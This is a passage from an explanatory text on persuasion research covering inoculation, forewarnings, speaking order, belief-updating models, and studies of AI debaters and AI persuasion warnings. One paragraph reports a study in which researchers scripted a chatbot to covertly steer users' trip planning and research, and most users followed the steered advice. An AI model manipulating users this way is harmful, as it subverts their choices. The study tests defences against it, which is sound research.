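An experiment that shows people only misleading items can't tell the last two rows apart. Researchers use signal detection theory to separate them. It converts each rejection rate into a position on a standard bell curve, *z*, and measures the ability to tell the two kinds of headline apart as

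*d*′ = *z*(share of false items rejected) − *z*(share of true items rejected)

In the example, *d*′ is 1.09 before training. After training, it is 1.37 if the reader's judgment improved and 1.05 if the reader only became more suspicious.

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) applied this kind of analysis to existing data on *Bad News* and similar games. They concluded that players had mostly become more likely to call any item false. That would be a serious drawback outside the laboratory. If 950 of the 1,000 headlines a person sees are true, and the person becomes ten percentage points more likely to reject true and false headlines alike, they will reject five more false headlines and 95 more true ones.

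A later and larger analysis reached the opposite conclusion. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, which found that inoculation improved people's discernment without making them generally distrustful. This is the best evidence that the training does more than spread suspicion, at least on average. It is stronger evidence than a reanalysis of a few games because it covers many more people and several kinds of treatment.

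#### Recognising manipulation and judging truth

Evidence about "discernment" doesn't quite settle the matter, because the word can refer to different abilities, such as separating manipulative posts from neutral ones or true claims from false ones. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe five studies with 7,286 people in which training about emotional manipulation helped people identify it but did not help them tell truth from falsehood. Truth discernment improved only when the researchers combined the training with a prompt to think about accuracy.

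A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the training makes people *δ* percentage points less likely to believe any headline that uses emotional manipulation, and has no other effect. If such language appears in a share *e*F of false headlines and *e*T of true ones, the gap between belief in true and false headlines changes by

*δ* × (*e*F − *e*T)

If 60 per cent of false headlines and 30 per cent of true ones are manipulative, a *δ* of 10 widens the gap between false and true headlines by three points. If the shares are equal, the gap stays the same. "Another child nearly killed at Mill Road" might be both manipulative and true, while a calm sentence giving a false injury rate would pass a test for manipulation.

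The value of the training therefore depends on how closely the technique correlates with falsehood in what people read. Researchers who pair manipulative false items with neutral true ones build that correlation into the experiment and will tend to find a benefit. The five studies largely removed it by varying truth and emotional language separately, and researchers who do this shouldn't expect recognizing the technique alone to help. Both designs are legitimate, but neither shows how strong the correlation is in a real news feed.

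People can also learn to recognise manipulation without changing their behaviour. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested an interface designed to detect manipulation in chatbot conversations. In their trial, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with an AI system that the researchers had scripted to steer them at certain points. Without any intervention, participants followed the steered recommendations 71.7 per cent of the time. Teaching participants about the manipulative tactics beforehand, known as prebunking, did not significantly reduce that rate. With about 30 people in each group, however, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

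Participants flagged very few of the manipulative turns, and four fifths flagged none. Those who were generally less susceptible to misinformation flagged more, but they were not significantly less likely to follow the recommendations. In this setting, the skill that prebunking usually aims to improve was a poor predictor of whether people followed the recommendations.

### Protecting true and false beliefs

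A further problem is that refuting particular arguments in advance can protect a belief whether or not it is true. One of McGuire's truisms was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend for the general public. McGuire wrote refutations to defend this belief just as he did for regular tooth-brushing, and he supported both the defences and the attacks with what he called "(purportedly) factual information". At the end of the session he told the students that he had prepared the messages for propaganda purposes, without necessarily respecting the evidence or expert opinion.

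People who call inoculation a defence against misinformation assume that its designer knows which side is right. A tobacco company could use the same method to make smokers less open to a doctor's warning, by mentioning a mild version of the medical evidence and answering it before they hear the full version.

The effect on accuracy depends on how often the protected belief is true. Suppose an opponent's speech converts 30 per cent of an unprepared audience but only 20 per cent of an inoculated one. Suppose also that each question has two possible answers, and that the audience starts out with the right one on a share *q* of the questions. Inoculation then keeps 10 per cent of the audience from changing their minds each time, which preserves a right answer on some questions and a wrong one on the rest. Average accuracy changes by

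10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 10(2*q* − 1) percentage points

When *q* is .8, inoculation improves accuracy by six points. At .5 it makes no difference, and at .2 it lowers accuracy by six points, because the opponent is usually trying to correct a mistake.

The calculation assumes that inoculation works equally well for true and false beliefs. It may work better for true ones, since a bad argument ought to be easier to refute convincingly than a good one. If the resident's opponent claims that roundabouts increase serious injuries, and records from other junctions show the reverse, the resident can quote those records. An advocate on the wrong side would have to invent figures or answer a weaker argument than the opponent will use. The classic experiments can't show whether this gives truth an advantage, because the researchers wrote the material for both sides and didn't limit either side to the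 facts.

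## Warning people that someone will try to persuade them

A forewarning tells people that someone will try to persuade them, or what that person will argue, and leaves them to think of their own replies. In McGuire's terms, it supplies the threat without the refutation. It takes much less work to write than an inoculation, which requires the writer to know the opponent's arguments and have answers to them.

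At a public meeting about Mill Road, the chair might say, "The next speaker is here to change your minds." This warning of intent gives the audience nothing specific to prepare for. If the chair instead gives a warning of topic and position, such as "The next speaker will argue for a roundabout," listeners can start thinking about cyclists and roadworks before the speaker starts. Many experimenters have given both warnings at once, which makes it harder to tell how either one works.

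### How a warning might work

Researchers have proposed several ways a warning could affect persuasion. One is advance counterarguing, in which people use the time before the message to think of objections to it and reasons for their own view. To do this, they need to know what the speaker will argue and have enough time and interest to think about it.

Another explanation is reactance, a motive to protect a freedom that seems threatened. People who hear that a speaker intends to change their opinion may reject the message just to show that they can keep their own opinion. This could happen even if they don't know the message's topic. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) describes an experiment by Fukada in which people warned of the intent to persuade were more worried about manipulation than people who were not warned.

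People may also discount a source because of its motive, as shoppers do when a company praises its own products. The textbook publisher Lumen Learning gives the example of an expert witness paid by the lawyers in a case.

People need time to prepare counterarguments before a message, but reactance and discounting can begin as soon as the speaker starts. In *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, Hass and Grady (1975) used this difference to separate the processes, warning people either ten minutes before a message or immediately before it. Warning people of the intent to persuade reduced persuasion at both times, but warning them of the topic and position did so only when it came ten minutes ahead. This fits the idea that the two warnings work differently, though the experiment had only about 20 people for each combination of warning and timing.

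### Petty and Cacioppo's thought-listing experiments

In *Forewarning, Cognitive Responding, and Resistance to Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1977) tested directly whether people argue against a message before they hear it. They warned students that an expert would argue for a position the students opposed, on a topic that mattered to them. The students then wrote down their thoughts before the message arrived, a technique called thought listing. Wood and Quinn cite this as one of several studies in which people produced thoughts against the coming message and in support of their own views.

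The students then received the message. In the first experiment, Petty and Cacioppo compared 80 warned students with 40 who had received neither warning nor message, and in the second they compared 30 with 15. On average, the warned students opposed the speaker's position more strongly than the comparison students did, by *d* = 0.74 in the first experiment and 0.75 in the second.

But writing down thoughts may have increased the resistance. Asking people to list their thoughts gives them a reason to think of objections, and few audiences outside a laboratory are asked to do this. The results show that people can argue against a message in advance and that doing so is associated with strong resistance, but they are weak evidence of how much an ordinary warning achieves.

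### Before and after the message

Wood and Quinn ran two meta-analyses, one of attitudes measured between the warning and the message, and one of attitudes measured after the message. In every study, the message opposed what the audience believed. A positive *d* means that the warning moved people toward the speaker's position, and a negative *d* means away from it.

| Studies | Before the message | After the message |
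|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.37 (20 studies) | −0.38 (17) |
| Topic with immediate personal importance | −0.31 (3) | −0.92 (6) |
| Topic with less importance | 0.07 (3) | −0.01 (6) |
| People listed their thoughts after the warning | −0.02 (4) | −0.64 (3) |
| A task distracted people after the warning | 0.60 (2) | 0.20 (3) |

After the message, people who had been warned were less persuaded than people who heard the same message without a warning. The average effect of −0.38 is equivalent to an *r* of about .19. If half of all listeners were persuaded, that would mean about 41 per cent of those who were warned and 59 per cent of those who were not. The effect is more than twice as large as the average advantage of a refutational message over a one-sided one.

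The warnings did not usually cancel the message's effect. In seven studies, people who received both the warning and the message were slightly closer to the speaker's position afterward than people who received neither (*d* = 0.21). But when Wood and Quinn allowed for real differences between studies, the confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.61, so even the direction of the average effect is uncertain.

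The effect of warnings also varied widely. A rough calculation from the published totals gives a 95 per cent prediction interval of about −1.2 to 0.4 for the next study of this kind. Much of the variation seems to depend on how much the topic mattered to people. In several experiments, students heard about a new university policy, such as compulsory exams for final-year students, that would take effect either immediately or years later. Warnings produced strong resistance when the topic mattered, although the six estimates ranged from −0.17 to −2.70, and no detectable resistance when it didn't.

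#### Why people agreed in advance

More surprisingly, people who expected to hear an opposing argument moved toward it, on average, before hearing it. McGuire and Millman proposed in 1965 that this protects self-esteem. If you expect a speaker to persuade you, you can avoid feeling gullible by deciding that you already partly agreed.

The conditions fit that explanation fairly well. The shift was large when the warning described the speaker as an expert (0.71) and absent when the speaker was a peer (−0.04). When the experimenters said they had cancelled the message, the shift almost disappeared (0.08). Learning that someone held the opposite view doesn't seem to have caused the shift, because people who knew about the message but did not expect to hear it showed no significant change.

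Studies with expert speakers also tended to describe the message as highly persuasive and use factual topics, so Wood and Quinn could not fully separate these influences. Another possibility is that people move toward the middle of the scale to seem reasonable. They could do this without knowing what the speaker thinks, so the small effect of warnings that gave only the topic (0.11) counts against this explanation. But in two experiments, the shift was larger when people expected a discussion with someone who disagreed (0.87) than when they expected to answer privately (0.29). Both motives may operate, depending on whom people expect to face.

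McGuire and Millman measured attitudes both before and after the message. Their participants moved toward the speaker by 0.24 before the message, but after it the warning had made no difference. If a pollster questioned the Mill Road audience just after the chair's warning, the warning might seem to have helped the speaker, however it affected the speech's persuasiveness.

#### Which process does the evidence favour?

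The effects of distraction support the idea that warned people prepare counterarguments before the message arrives. When people had to solve puzzles or do some other task after the warning, the resistance disappeared, which should not have happened if resisting took little thought. The effects of delay also support this idea, at least for topics that mattered to people. In three experiments that varied the delay, people resisted more when the message came two to ten minutes after the warning than when it came immediately (a difference of 0.34).

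Wood and Quinn are sceptical about reactance, partly because warnings of intent alone did not reduce persuasion noticeably more than warnings of topic and position (−0.45 and −0.42). However, people who know only that a speaker wants to persuade them can't rehearse objections in advance, so the effect of these warnings must come from something else, such as reactance, discounting or more critical attention once the message begins. We can't tell which from the distraction studies, because all three used warnings of topic and position. Advance counterarguing therefore explains reasonably well why warnings of topic and position work, but it remains unclear why warnings of intent alone do.

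### A warning about AI persuasion

A general warning about AI chatbots is mostly a warning of persuasive intent, since nobody can know in advance what every chatbot will argue. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (September 2026, not yet peer reviewed), Orchinik and Rand tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans.

The warning was only a few sentences long. It said that large language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may select information to favour one side. Participants gave their opinion, saw either this warning or none, exchanged at least three rounds of messages with an AI system, and gave their opinion again. The researchers instructed the AI to argue against each person's starting view, or in a randomly chosen direction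 if that view was near the middle of the scale.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The final score combined answers to four opinion questions with a choice between two charities, one opposing gentrification and one promoting mixed-use housing and zoning reform. The warning reduced this score by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.89).

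In the second experiment, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The topics included gun background checks, the death penalty and the minimum wage. People who read the general warning changed their attitudes by 3.23 points less than the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was 3.50 points for people who were also told which side the AI would take.

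Naming the direction therefore added about a quarter of a point, well within chance. But the published figures imply a margin of error of about three points either way, so an extra benefit as large as that of the general warning could have gone undetected. There is also reason to expect little benefit, because the AI's position would become obvious as soon as it began to argue, and a conversation that starts right after the warning leaves people little time to prepare.

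#### Half of the effect, or a quarter?

Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1 per cent (interval 36.8 to 59.5). But they also report an average reduction of 2.06 points, which is only about 24 per cent of the 8.42-point average change without a warning.

The two figures can differ because one averages the percentage reductions for each topic, while the other is the percentage reduction in the average shift. Suppose a warning removes two points from a four-point shift on one topic and two points from a twelve-point shift on another. The reductions are 50 per cent and 17 per cent, but overall the warning has removed four points out of 16, or 25 per cent. If the study measured the first topic much more precisely, the average of the percentages, weighted by precision, will be close to 50.

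The percentage method may also exaggerate the benefit. The second experiment had only about 27 people for each combination of topic and warning. If the control group for a topic happened to show a large shift in opinion, the warning would seem to have prevented a larger share of the change. Dividing by that larger shift would also make the percentage look more precise, so it would get more weight in the average.

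Another problem works in the opposite direction. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, even if nothing has persuaded them. The AI usually argued toward the middle, so some of the 8.42 points may be ordinary drift that a warning could not prevent. If two points were drift, the warning would have removed about a third of the real persuasion. The interval for the 8.42 is also very wide, from 0.50 to 16.34, and "roughly half" is more exact than the data allow. The reduction of about two points is the firmer result.

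It is also unclear whether people were less persuaded or just less willing to admit it. Someone who has read that chatbots manipulate people may not want to report a large change of mind a few minutes later. The charity choice in the first experiment was harder to fake because it involved real money, but it was only one of five items in the score.

### Less persuasion is not more accuracy

The researchers chose disputed political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. A person who moves four points instead of eight on the death penalty has been less influenced by the AI, but is not necessarily closer to a right answer. One of the 15 questions, whether illegal immigration increases crime, is largely factual. Even on that question, the AI argued against the participant's position, and the researchers measured how far participants moved rather than whether their answers were correct.

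As with inoculation, a warning's effect on accuracy depends on how often the persuader is right. Suppose an AI wins over 20 people in 100 when its answer is right and 12 when it is wrong, and a warning halves both figures. If the AI is right half of the time, the warning cuts the gain in average accuracy from 4 percentage points to 2. If it is right only a fifth of the time, the warning cuts the loss from 5.6 points to 2.8. A warning that weakens true and false arguments equally therefore helps when the AI misleads people overall and does harm when the AI informs them. To help in both cases, a warning would have to make people resist false arguments more than true ones.

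The older studies give little sign that warnings mainly make people more careful. If they did, warnings should hurt weak arguments more than strong ones. Wood and Quinn checked whether argument strength changed the effect that warnings had after the message and found no significant difference. With only 17 studies, the check could easily have missed one, and a strong argument can still be false. But people who counterargue in advance use the time to defend what they already believe, rather than to think neutrally.

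Warnings could do considerable harm where AI systems correct mistakes. Orchinik and Rand cite earlier work in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but less so among people who distrusted AI. A warning might make people who believe such theories harder to correct. This is only a possibility, because the people who distrusted AI probably differed in other ways too.

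Orchinik and Rand's results are somewhat reassuring, because general trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100 after a warning. That fall was not significant, and one of more than about 2.4 points is unlikely. But people can keep their general trust in AI and still dismiss a correct argument in the conversation they were just warned about. To test whether warnings cause this, researchers would have to show the same warning before some conversations in which the AI argues for answers known to be true and others in which it argues for answers known to be false. Orchinik and Rand leave the effect on beneficial persuasion to future work.

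### Labels as warnings

A label saying that an AI wrote a text gives less information than any of these warnings, because it identifies the source but not the source's purpose or position. It could still work as a warning if readers assume that AI-written text is meant to influence them, but readers who see the AI as a neutral reference tool might trust the text more.

A "Sponsored" label reveals a motive. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, these labels and a warning together removed only about 15 per cent of the persuasive assistant's advantage over the search page, with a margin of error from zero to about 30 per cent. This reduction is clearly smaller than Orchinik and Rand's "half", but compatible with the quarter that their averages in points imply.

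The shopping experiment's result might be weak because the topic mattered little to the audience. Choosing an e-book probably matters less to most people than immigration or the death penalty, and warnings in the older studies had almost no effect on topics that mattered little. But the shopping experiment was not designed to test this explanation, and it differed in many other ways, including the outcome it measured.

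Even a more effective label might not have led to better choices. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so a shopper who avoided every labelled book would have escaped the sales pitch but not ended up with a better book on average.

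## Speaking first or speaking last

The chair of the Mill Road meeting can give the same warning about both speakers, but one of them has to go first. Psychologists call an advantage for the side heard first primacy, and an advantage for the side heard last recency. They have looked for a general rule for a century, but the evidence doesn't support one. Which speaker benefits seems to depend on how much time passes, how hard the audience thinks and when people have to give an opinion.

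### The law of primacy

In 1925 Frederick Hansen Lund gave college students a document supporting one side of a controversial issue, then a second supporting the other. The one they read first had more influence, whichever side it took. Lund called this the "law of primacy in persuasion". Researchers generally accepted it until 1950, when Cromwell found the opposite.

Carl Hovland, who had tested the Army radio talks, studied the question with his colleagues at Yale in *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion* (1957). According to the encyclopedia article *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many studies in this work found primacy, others recency and others neither. Hovland and Mandell repeated Lund's experiment for the book and could not reproduce his result.

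Other chapters suggested why the results varied. Luchins gave people a two-part description of a boy who seemed friendly in one part and shy in the other, and the first part influenced their impression of him more. This effect shrank or reversed when Luchins warned people against hasty judgments or gave them an unrelated task between the two parts. *Primacy and Recency Effects*, from the textbook publisher LibreTexts, says that primacy is much stronger when we judge people, while presentations can produce strong recency. But Luchins's results suggest that primacy depends a good deal on the procedure even when we judge people.

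To study commitment, Hovland, Campbell and Brock had students hear one side of an issue, write down their opinions and then hear the other side. Students who expected their opinions to be published changed them less after hearing the second side than students who wrote anonymously. A show of hands between the two speeches on the roundabout might therefore help whoever spoke first.

### Miller and Campbell's trial experiment

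Norman Miller and Donald Campbell (1959), in *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements*, showed that timing alone could produce either a primacy or a recency effect. They edited the transcript of a damages trial over a defective vaporizer, putting all of the plaintiff's material in one block and all of the defendant's in another. Some participants heard the plaintiff's block first, and others heard the defendant's first.

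Miller and Campbell also varied two delays. The second block came either straight after the first or a week later, and participants gave their opinions either straight after the second block or a week after that. The researchers based their predictions on how people forget, quickly at first and then more slowly.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a block has an influence of 100 when people have just heard it, 80 after they have heard another block, 40 after a week and 32 after two weeks. Suppose also that going first increases a side's influence by a quarter. The last column of the table shows Miller and Campbell's actual results.

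| Gap between the sides | Gap before the questions | First side | Second side | Result in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80 × 1.25 = 100 | 100 | No order effect |
| None | One week | 40 × 1.25 = 50 | 40 | Primacy |
| One week | None | 40 × 1.25 = 50 | 100 | Recency |
| One week | One week | 32 × 1.25 = 40 | 40 | No order effect |

If people hear the two sides a week apart and answer questions right after the second, they have forgotten much of the first but still remember the second well, so the second wins. If they hear one side right after the other and answer a week later, they have forgotten about the same amount of each, so the first side wins because of its extra quarter.

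Forgetting can't produce primacy without that extra quarter. The second side is always more recent, so on memory alone it would do at least as well as the first in every row. Miller and Campbell had to assume that going first carries its own advantage, and their experiment does not show where it comes from. People might pay more attention at the start, or they might form an opinion and then defend it.

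The memory half of the explanation also has a problem. Miller and Campbell found that how much participants remembered did not account for their changes in opinion. Studies by Insko and by Watts and McGuire in 1964 also gave little support to the idea that messages persuade people because they remember the contents. People may keep an opinion long after they have forgotten the arguments for it. The pattern of results could therefore be real even if forgetting the arguments does not cause it.

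The results suggest that the best slot for the residents of Mill Road depends on the date of the vote. If both sides speak at one meeting and the vote is a week later, going first may be better. If one resident speaks on Monday, the opponent on Thursday, and the vote is on Friday, the opponent has the better slot, and the first speaker has more reason to refute the opponent's arguments in advance.

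### How hard the audience thinks

Miller and Campbell's four arrangements don't account for how much the case mattered to the audience. In *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, Curtis Haugtvedt and Duane Wegener (1994) proposed that which side benefits depends on elaboration, or how hard people think about the issue. In two experiments, people read two opposing messages on an issue that the researchers had made more or less personally relevant. The first message had more influence when the issue was more relevant and people presumably thought harder about it, while the second had more influence when the issue was less relevant.

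Haugtvedt and Wegener explained this by the strength of attitudes. Someone who thinks carefully about the first message connects its arguments to other things they know, so the resulting attitude is hard to change, and they can also use the first message to find fault with the second. Someone who only skims the first message forms a weak attitude, which the second message easily replaces. A resident who drives along Mill Road every day would therefore tend to side with the first speaker, and a visitor with the last.

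However, *Motivation to Think and Order Effects in Persuasion* (Petty, Tormala and colleagues, 2001) found that this depends on how the material is divided. When people received the two sides as clearly separate messages, those more motivated to think leaned more toward the first side, as Haugtvedt and Wegener would expect. When the same kind of material came as one continuous stream, those more motivated to think leaned more toward the last side. A reader may form an opinion at a clear break but keep gathering information if there isn't one. It is hard to say whether readers would treat a debate in which the speakers alternate every hundred words or so as separate messages or as one stream.

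There seems to be no meta-analysis of speaking order comparable to O'Keefe's review of sidedness, and no large preregistered replication of the 1959 or 1994 experiments. We therefore can't give an average effect or a prediction interval for going first. The nearest thing to a synthesis is *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005), a review of accounting studies that used one model of how people combine evidence. Auditors and investors in such studies usually weigh items of information rather than speeches by advocates.

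### The belief-adjustment model

That model comes from *Order Effects in Belief Updating* by Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992). They proposed that people start from their current belief, the anchor, and adjust it as each new piece of evidence arrives. The size of the adjustment depends on the strength of the evidence and on the current belief. As Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) describe the model in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, the stronger a belief already is, the more negative evidence lowers it and the less positive evidence raises it.

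In its simplest form, for a belief between 0 and 1 and an argument of strength *s*, the model says:

after a favourable argument: new belief = old belief + *s* × (1 − old belief)

after an unfavourable argument: new belief = old belief − *s* × old belief

Each argument moves the person's belief a fraction of the remaining distance toward the end of the scale it supports. The full model also multiplies each adjustment by the person's sensitivity to favourable or unfavourable evidence, which is set to 1 here.

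Suppose a listener begins at .5 on whether the roundabout would reduce injuries and hears one argument on each side, with strengths of +.6 and −.6. If the favourable argument comes first:

.5 + .6 × .5 = .8, then .8 − .6 × .8 = .32

If the unfavourable argument comes first:

.5 − .6 × .5 = .2, then .2 + .6 × .8 = .68

The last speaker wins both times, although the two arguments are equally strong. The first speaker moves the listener by .3, which gives the second speaker more room to move the listener back, in this case by .48.

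A listener who followed the rules of probability would end at .5 in either order. Moving from .5 to .8 raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, and an equally strong opposing argument would divide them by four, back to 1:1. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls this property path independence and describes order effects as departures from it. It also cites work by Schreiner and colleagues in which people often gave too much weight to the latest outcome in a sequence.

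#### What the model predicts

A little algebra gives the size of the order effect. If the favourable argument has strength *a* and the unfavourable one strength *b*, the difference between the two final beliefs is

*a* × *b*

whatever the listener believed at the start. In the example it is .6 × .6 = .36, which is the gap between .32 and .68. Two arguments of strength .2 would leave a gap of only .04. Speaking order should therefore matter most when both speakers have strong arguments.

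When both arguments point the same way, their order should make no difference to the listener's final position. A listener who starts at .5 and hears favourable arguments of strength .6 and .3 moves to .8 and then .86 if the stronger comes first, or to .65 and then .86 if the weaker does.

Experiments have supported several of these predictions. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports a recency effect when the evidence conflicted, and a stronger one when the conflicting items were further apart in value. The effect persisted after training designed to help people understand the task. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) extended the research to auditors, so the research isn't limited to students judging unfamiliar problems.

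Of these tests, the one in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett and colleagues, 2021) is the closest to a debate. Participants saw evidence about the lengths of some sticks from two speakers, one who wanted them to think the sticks were long and one who wanted them to think the sticks were short. Participants responded after each piece of evidence, and they gave more weight to the second piece even when the two were equally strong. But the speakers only selected evidence and could not answer each other.

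The model looks less plausible for very strong arguments. An argument of strength 1 takes belief to 1, and an objection of strength .6 then lowers it to .4. So even if a speaker had proved that injuries fell at every converted junction, the audience would end up more doubtful than it started, just because the opponent spoke afterward.

#### When people give their opinion

The formulas apply when people give an opinion after each item, as Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues state in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*. Hogarth and Einhorn expected a different process when people give only one opinion, at the end of the sequence. People may then form an anchor from the early material and make a single adjustment for the rest. For short, simple items judged this way, the model predicts primacy.

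The first speaker can gain this advantage if the listener pays less attention to the second argument. Suppose a listener starts with a belief of .5 and adds up two arguments worth +.6 and −.6. If both get equal attention, they cancel out and belief stays at .5. If the second gets half as much attention, the total is +.3 when the favourable side goes first, and belief rises to .65. When the favourable side goes second, belief falls to .35.

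However, people may be unable to hold complicated material in mind until the end. Hogarth and Einhorn thought they would then update their opinions as they went along, which again favours the last items, even if nobody asks for an opinion before the end. They also expected attention to decline during a long series, which favours the first items. A debate is both complicated and long, so the model gives no firm prediction for a judge who decides only at the end.

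Miller and Campbell's results fit the model only partly. Trial testimony is complicated, so the model seems to predict a recency effect when people hear the two sides back to back and answer immediately, but Miller and Campbell found no order effect in that condition. The model also has no term for forgetting, so it can't explain why a week's delay mattered.

The model also conflicts with Haugtvedt and Wegener's explanation, in which a listener who has thought hard about the first speech is more resistant to the second. In the model, the further the first speaker has moved a listener, the further the second can move them back. Both can be right, because a belief can be extreme without being well considered. In the worked example, the second speaker wins only if the listener gives the second argument more than 62.5 per cent of its full strength. A careful listener who has already thought of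 replies to that argument may give it less, and then the first speaker wins.

### Sequential debates between AI systems

Two speakers who take several turns each might seem to cancel out the order effect. In the model they don't. With three turns each, all of strength .6, and the favourable side going first, belief moves as follows:

.5 → .80 → .32 → .73 → .29 → .72 → .29

With more rounds, the last speaker wins by slightly more than with one turn each, and the final belief of a person who updates step by step moves closer to .286 rather than to .5. Removing the last speaker's advantage would therefore require something other than a longer debate.

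In a sequential AI debate, the second debater also sees the first debater's argument before replying in the same round. Over three rounds, the second debater can answer all three of its opponent's turns, while the first can answer only two. Any advantage from going second could therefore come from the extra chance to reply as well as from position in the text.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether the second debater does better. Four language models (GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, with three turns each of about 200 words. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. The questions had no agreed right answers, so the results measure persuasion, not accuracy.

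Each of the six pairs of models had 290 sequential debates, and each model opened half of them. Without an order effect, the second debater should have won about 145 debates in each pair. It won more than that in all six pairs, and far more than chance would produce in every pair except GPT-o3 against Gemini.

The researchers plotted the win counts, but in the text they described the bias only by its statistical significance. By the usual two-sided test, the second debater would need at least 163 wins out of 290, or 56 per cent, for the bias to be significant. A result that would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times would need about 174 wins, or 60 per cent. "Highly significant" therefore suggests that the split in those five pairings was around 60 to 40 or wider. These calculations treat the 290 debates as independent, although each question came up twice.

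#### Did the order cause it?

Part of the advantage may have come from the positions the debaters defended. The model that opened a sequential debate also chose its side, and its opponent had to take the other. Before choosing, the opening model read a description of the judge that was designed to conflict with its own beliefs. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might read about a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. Models often switched sides to suit this imaginary judge.

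But the real judge never played that role. Carro and colleagues instructed it to be objective, and on a given question it chose the same side in about 86 per cent of the sequential debates. The opening debater may often have picked the side that the real judge usually rejected and left its opponent the side more likely to win.

Having each model open half of the debates doesn't remove this problem. If both models in a pair chose the same side of a question, that side went first in both of their debates. If they chose opposite sides, each side went first once, so the comparison was fair.

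A small bias of this kind could have a noticeable effect. Suppose the judge picks its preferred side 80 per cent of the time whatever the order, and the opening debater leaves that side to its opponent in 60 per cent of debates. The second debater then wins

.6 × .8 + .4 × .2 = .56

or 56 per cent of debates, with no order effect at all. The actual figures may be quite different, and there are good reasons to expect some advantage from an extra reply and the last word. But the experiment can't show how much of the second debater's success came from speaking second. A better test would assign the sides at random and have each side open half of the debates on every question.

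It would also help to separate the effect of the debater's extra reply from the effect of text order on the judge. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a suitable way to measure the effect of order. It puts the same strong piece of evidence either first or in one of three later positions, leaves everything else unchanged, and compares the probabilities that a language model states. It measures the difference in decibans, where adding ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten and moving from .5 to .8 adds about six. Researchers could run the same test on opening statements that two debaters wrote without seeing each other's work.

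The debate format also affected how the models compared. Carro and colleagues rated the four debaters on the Elo scale, which is used in chess to measure skill from wins and losses. In sequential debates, GPT-4o came last with −59.8, behind Gemini at −53.8. When both debaters wrote at the same time, GPT-4o scored −35.3 and Gemini −88.3. The format therefore changed which of the two appeared more persuasive, though the gap in the sequential debates was very small.

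### Simultaneous turns and swapped positions

Having both debaters write at the same time is the usual way to remove the second debater's extra reply. Over three rounds, each can then answer two of the other's turns, and neither gets the last word.

One drawback is that both final turns now go unanswered, so either debater can save a weak claim for the last round, when the opponent can't expose it. In a sequential debate, only the second debater can do this. A rule against new claims in the last round would solve the problem if someone could enforce it.

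Even when debaters write their turns simultaneously, one side comes first in the transcript the judge reads, so researchers show each debate in both orders. Carro and colleagues did this with their simultaneous debates, so 12 debates on a question produced 24 decisions by the judge. They couldn't do it with sequential debates, because a reply makes no sense before the argument it answers.

*Arguing for the Truth*, another study of AI debate, used a different kind of swap, running every debate twice, first with Gemini 1.5 Pro as Debater A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as Debater B, and then with the roles reversed. Each model argued for both the right and the wrong answers. This stops a more skilful model from always helping the same answer, but it doesn't replace showing the judge the same arguments in both orders.

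#### Balanced averages and biased readers

Swapping the order of the arguments for half the readers corrects the average opinion, but it doesn't correct each reader's opinion. In the worked example, a reader who sees the favourable argument first ends at .32, and one who sees it last ends at .68. The average is .50, as it should be for two equally strong arguments, but each reader is off by .18 in the direction of the argument they saw last.

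Now suppose that one answer is right and has a better argument, with a strength of .7 against .5 for the wrong answer. Fifty readers see the arguments in each order, and all of them start at .5:

| Order | After the first argument | Final belief in the right answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer first | .85 | .425 | Wrong |
| Right answer last | .25 | .775 | Right |
| Average | | .60 | |

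The average belief is .60, so a researcher who averages the probabilities will correctly conclude that the right answer has the better case, but one who counts choices will find a tie, with 50 readers choosing each answer. That tie looks like evidence that the debaters were equally persuasive and the readers had no bias, even though speaking order decided every choice. Comparing the results for the two orders before combining them avoids this mistake.

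When a language model is the judge, swapping the order can also correct an individual decision. The researcher can run the model once with each order, in separate conversations so that the first run doesn't affect the second, and average the two probabilities. In the example, the average is .60, which gives the right answer.

A person who reads a debate in both orders can't forget the first reading before starting the second. In their 2026 experiments, which used simultaneous turns because of the earlier result, Carro and colleagues took debates on 100 specific claims and swapped the order of the arguments to make 200 versions. Each human participant judged only one debate, in one order. Swapping the order protects the average from an order effect, but if the participants were as sensitive to order as the reader in the example, many of them would still have made the wrong choice because of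 which side they read last.

One solution is to give the same debate to two people in opposite orders and average the probabilities they give, but this doubles the number of judges needed for each decision. A person who has to decide alone could wait until both sides have finished before forming a view, though on Hogarth and Einhorn's account that may just move the advantage to the first speaker.

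## Hearing a separate human advocate for each side

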